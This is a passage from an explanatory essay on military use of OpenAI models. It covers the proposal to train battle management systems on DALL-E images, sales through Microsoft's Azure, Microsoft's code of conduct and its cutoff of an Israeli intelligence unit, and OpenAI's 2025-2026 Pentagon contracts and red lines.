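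Brianna Rosen, a visiting fellow at Oxford who worked on the US National Security Council under President Obama, made the broader claim that nobody can build a battle management system without contributing at least indirectly to civilian harm. She added that companies could not be confident that their technology would never have physical effects in war without written guarantees from governments, and that even those probably would not be legally binding. Her point about guarantees is a strong reply to a company that presents its usage policy as proof that no harm will result. Rosen also said that the technology could as easily help people as harm them, and that governments make a political choice between the two. Her point about guarantees does not show that every battle management system does more harm than good, and she did not claim that it did.

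Even so, the January 2024 policy may not have forbidden the proposal. OpenAI told users not to use its service "to harm" others, which sounds like a rule about purpose. An engineer who generates pictures of tanks is trying to train a recogniser, and the policy left unclear whether that purpose includes later attacks on tanks that the recogniser identifies. The old ban on military use covered too much, but it was easy to apply here because battle management was plainly military. Applying the new rule required deciding how far users were responsible for the later effects of their work.

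### Paperwork, distance and precision

One could object that the argument also applies to paperwork. An army cannot fight without payroll, so a company whose software helps process it also contributes to "preparation for warfighting". The Intercept came close to accepting this when it wrote in January 2024 that even nonviolent uses would aid "an institution whose main purpose is lethality". Anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer the old ban, read broadly, including its effect on naval piers.

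Suchman's comment about command and control suggests a narrower position. One can object to software that helps an army find targets, such as a recogniser trained on tank columns, and still accept a payroll program, which does much the same thing for an army as for a hospital. Some cases, such as the report on artillery shells, will fall in between, but the distinction is still useful.

Another reply is that responsibility weakens with distance. The Intercept compared this to the argument that a company that makes a gun, or trains the person who fires it, is not responsible for where it is aimed. OpenAI's principles also treat distance as a matter of degree, since reviewers must consider "proximity to the use of force", among other things. The reply has some merit, because between a DALL-E prompt and an artillery strike, engineers choose the images and test the recogniser, officers decide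 whether to rely on it, and a commander decides whether to fire. A commander who orders an unlawful strike bears most of the blame.

But a supplier's distance from the final use excuses it mainly when it can't foresee that use. A steelmaker may not know whether its steel will end up in a bridge or a tank, but a company that sells images "to train battle management systems" knows what they are for. Its distance is therefore a better excuse for a particular bad strike than for the ordinary work of the system it helped to build.

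The third reply is that better recognition might spare civilians. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its principles, saying that AI may help people who decide on the use of force to act "with greater precision" and make fewer mistakes. In its letter to Amnesty, it also argued that AI could help democracies deter aggression and perhaps make future conflict less likely. If a recogniser can tell a bus from a troop carrier, people could die if it is withheld. Rosen's claim that every such system contributes to some civilian harm does not refute this argument, because armies without the system would harm civilians too.

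More precise targeting can still lead to more mistakes in total if the number of strikes rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 100 strikes a month and 4 hit the wrong target. If better recognition halves the error rate to 2%, wrong strikes fall to 2 a month if the army still carries out 100 strikes, but rise to 6 if faster detection lets it carry out 300. Semafor's account of Ukrainian artillery is a reason to take the increase in strikes seriously, though more strikes could also end a war sooner. The reply also assumes that engineers train the software to recognise what should not be attacked, and the slide did not mention civilians.

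Khlaaf, who by September 2026 was chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that she was worried about private companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". She included both targeting recommendations and the limits that companies place on a state's military use, so she may not want OpenAI to settle these questions. OpenAI's principles likewise leave hard choices about force to accountable democratic governments. But OpenAI takes this as a reason to supply those governments within limits, while Khlaaf objects to companies having so much influence over targeting.

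## Whose rules applied when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models

In practice, Microsoft's rules applied. A Pentagon office that bought DALL-E through Azure OpenAI in 2023 would have had a contract with Microsoft, which does not appear to have banned military use. OpenAI never conceded that Azure customers were exempt from its own ban, but there is no public sign that it tried to enforce the ban on them. Since 2025 OpenAI has also sold to the Pentagon directly, which gives it more control over how the military uses its models, though the Pentagon helped write the terms.

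### What each company said

Military buyers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models, for example through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's $9 billion programme for buying cloud computing.

Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies would govern any use of DALL-E that the Pentagon bought through it. OpenAI told Poulson that it did "not offer opt-outs to our usage policies" and that he would have to ask Microsoft about its own policies. He also asked OpenAI roughly when military and intelligence agencies had started using Azure OpenAI, and it again referred him to Microsoft. Microsoft would not comment on whether its dealings with the military broke OpenAI's ban.

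These answers are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's policy covered Azure customers, a service member generating tank pictures for a battle management system in October 2023 would have been breaking it, and OpenAI had good reason to find out who was using the service. If the policy did not cover Azure customers, they had nothing to opt out of, so it was irrelevant that OpenAI offered no opt-outs. The companies' agreement might settle the question, but neither company quoted it.

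Poulson argued that the arrangement gave OpenAI revenue, brand recognition and "plausible deniability" for controversial uses. OpenAI's later statements lend this some support. When reporters asked about purchases through Azure by US Africa Command in 2024 and by the Israeli military in 2025, OpenAI replied each time that it had no partnership with the buyer. Those replies were probably true, but the reporters were asking about the use of its models, which does not require a partnership.

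Poulson is right that selling through Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI to distance itself from military uses, but there is no evidence that OpenAI set up the arrangement for that reason. Young firms commonly reach government customers through larger companies. Microsoft publicly announced in June 2023 that it would sell GPT-4 to government agencies, and Bloomberg reported then that the Pentagon's Defense Technical Information Center would experiment with the model. OpenAI also may not have been able to see what Azure customers were doing, since Microsoft ran the service.

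### Microsoft's code of conduct

A July 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* does not ban military use or mention weapons or war, and it does not refer customers to OpenAI's usage policy. The wording may have been different in October 2023, but if the code had banned military use then, Kuhns's talk would have been very strange.

The code does have rules that could affect a battle management system:

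- Customers must apply for access and may not go beyond the uses they described to Microsoft when they applied.
- An application may not make decisions that could injure someone "without appropriate human oversight".
- Customers may not use the service for activities that "significantly harm other individuals, organizations, or society".
- They may not use it for ongoing surveillance of a person without that person's valid consent.

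Read literally, the rule on harm would forbid most of what an army does in a war. Microsoft can't have read it that way, since it was openly selling the service to the armed forces. The oversight rule covers applications built on Azure OpenAI, so it would probably not have reached the DALL-E proposal. A recogniser trained on DALL-E's pictures would be separate software that didn't need to connect to the service again. The remaining requirement, to describe the use in advance, would have left the decision to Microsoft, whose own employee had suggested the use. The code therefore probably allowed the proposal. The slide's other contentious line, on analysing video "for surveillance and security purposes", is harder to reconcile with the code.

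Microsoft replaced this code in 2025 with one for all its business AI services. The April 2025 version still has no military clause. Its ban on harm is broader, covering use "in any manner that can inflict harm". The code also requires that people be able to monitor autonomous systems and intervene. Microsoft may, at its sole discretion, cut off customers who break the rules.

### The opt-out for federal customers

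A month before his talk, Kuhns said on a podcast that Azure OpenAI had guardrails against malicious use, and that Microsoft had agreed to let federal customers opt out of them because of the nature of their work. Poulson read this as a general exemption from Microsoft's "Responsible AI" constraints. Kuhns may have meant something narrower, such as the automatic filters that block certain requests. The 2025 code mentions customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified content filtering and/or abuse monitoring", which sounds like the same kind of arrangement.

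The 2024 code's content requirements applied whatever a customer's filter settings were, but a customer with weaker filters and less monitoring is less likely to be caught breaking the rules. There are sensible reasons for allowing this, since a filter designed to block violent material would keep interrupting an analyst summarising reports of a bombing. But Microsoft would have depended more on what its military customers told it.

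### Cutting off an Israeli intelligence unit

The best public test of whether Microsoft enforces its terms against a military involves Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. In March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The company data the reporters reviewed did not identify which OpenAI models the military used. Microsoft declined to comment.

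On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure in the surveillance of Palestinians. Amnesty International describes a system that stored and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, adding that like any company it decides what to offer its customers.

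So Microsoft does sometimes cut off a military customer, at least when the publicity is bad enough. But it acted over mass surveillance of civilians, not the use of AI in war, and it continued to supply the ministry with other products. The unit also appeared to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted, according to The Guardian's report as excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

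Microsoft also had a limited view of what the unit was doing. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* reported Smith's statement that the company never accessed the ministry's content and relied on its own business records, including financial statements and emails. Respecting customers' privacy is generally good policy, but a company that does not look at content will struggle to discover that a customer is generating pictures of tanks. Cutting off access would also do little once the pictures existed, because the customer could keep them and any recogniser trained on them.

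### Whether anyone used DALL-E this way

There is no public evidence that anyone used DALL-E images to train a battle management system, and Microsoft denied in April 2024 that this had happened. OpenAI's denial covered only its own dealings with defence agencies, though The Decoder added that OpenAI had not sold any tools directly to the military. None of this rules out an experiment that began later, or one that neither company knew about.

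The Pentagon used some OpenAI technology while the ban was in force. In March 2026, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarised a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the department had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. The account is credible, especially given the earlier news about the Defense Technical Information Center, and suggests that OpenAI's ban did not stop military customers from using its models through Microsoft. The report does not mention DALL-E or battle management, and the experiments may have been as routine as summarising documents.

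The Africa Command purchase is better documented but came later. In a procurement document of 30 September 2024, obtained by The Intercept, the command gave its reasons for buying cloud services from Microsoft without considering other sellers. The command said Microsoft's features, including "OpenAI tools", were essential to its mission, and warned that without Microsoft's AI its decisions could be slower and its "situational awareness" worse. The whole purchase was worth less than $15 million, and the document does not show how much of that was for OpenAI's models.

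The Intercept called it the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American military operations. Situational awareness is also much of what a battle management system provides. But the command said it needed search, language processing, machine learning and data analysis, not image generation, and OpenAI had dropped its ban by then. Khlaaf called the purchase "extremely alarming" because the tools often fabricate information. This concern about bad analysis is separate from her objection to DALL-E's pictures.

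Wiggers (2024) filed a public records request, *Azure OpenAI Service usage at the Department of Defense*, with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which had approved Africa Command's request. The agency searched its records on Microsoft's part of the cloud programme and found no internal guidelines for Azure OpenAI. It also found no audits, misuse reports or cases of restricted access from mid-April to December 2024. It said the Pentagon's AI office was the better place to ask, so such records may exist there. Still, an agency that approves purchases of the service might be expected to have some guidance on it.

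The service Kuhns was selling could not take most operational data. In April 2025, Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that the service could operate at every U.S. government classification level.

### OpenAI's own contracts

OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract in June 2025 to build prototypes for the AI office that had offered Kuhns's course. The company publicly emphasised health care for service members, data on military purchasing, and cyber defence. The government's description of the contract, in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, covers "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI said every use had to comply with its usage policies, according to AiNews.

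The contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which news reports usually gave as its value. HigherGov's record lists a potential award value of just under $2 million. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, pointed out that a separate $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command staff on AI had paid OpenAI more.

In January 2026 the Pentagon took a harder line on suppliers' rules, adopting a policy that its AI should face no usage limits beyond those in law. It planned to put "any lawful use" into its contracts, according to LexBlog. OpenAI accepted similar terms the next month when it put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. But it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, so the model could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon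 using ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, reached on 27 February 2026, goes further. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the department use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The company also set three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It said it could enforce them because the models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It said it would also control the safety software, involve its own cleared staff, and be able to end the contract if the government broke the terms.

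The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the company's red line on weapons. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, this sentence does not forbid the use. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contracts do not usually work that way and that the department can change many of its own rules at any time. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but none for the "Department policy" on human control. On that wording, the critics' argument is stronger, although unpublished parts of the contract could change that.

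Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused to let the military use its models on classified networks unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that a federal judge overturned in August 2026. The dispute shows how much pressure the Pentagon could put on a supplier that wanted stricter terms.

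### The contract files and "minimal refusal rates"

More documents came out in September 2026, when The Intercept published findings from over 400 pages it had obtained by suing the government. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that under their 2025 contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy as well as supply software, and could receive briefings on military missions and threats. OpenAI had earlier told a reporter to ask Microsoft, but its February 2026 contract amendment provides for its own engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

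The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI files. This is weak evidence about those companies, because the government had not yet released their equivalent agreements for classified networks. OpenAI said that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but outsiders can't confirm this from the released pages.

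A second dispute concerns how often OpenAI's models may refuse a military request. One file described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman also said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

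The government's handling of the file makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the file as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew that hours later, and said after several days that it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document without giving a date. The section with the same heading in the February agreement is entirely blacked out. OpenAI's account is plausible, since it is specific and the Pentagon supports it, but only the signed text would show whether it is correct. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

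### What direct contracts change

OpenAI has more power over military use of its models than it had in 2023, when it had a public ban but apparently no contract with the military users of Azure OpenAI, and referred questions about those users to Microsoft. Under the 2026 agreement, it can run its own checks, place staff near the users and end the deal. In exchange, it must now negotiate the limits with a customer that wants as few as possible, instead of setting them alone. The public can read only the parts of the agreement that OpenAI or the government chooses to release.

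These controls would not necessarily stop the use proposed on Kuhns's slide. Making pictures to train image-recognition software is lawful and crosses none of the three red lines. Keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent it, because users could download the pictures and use them to train software that runs on a drone. OpenAI's checks might flag the requests, and its staff could then ask what the pictures were for.

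The Pentagon can also still buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The partnership terms the two companies announced in October 2025 let OpenAI offer its models to US national security customers on any cloud, so it no longer needed Azure to reach them. Microsoft kept selling to them too, and in May 2026 both companies signed agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. In its published account of its February agreement, OpenAI does not explain whether its red lines apply when the Pentagon buys the same models from Microsoft.
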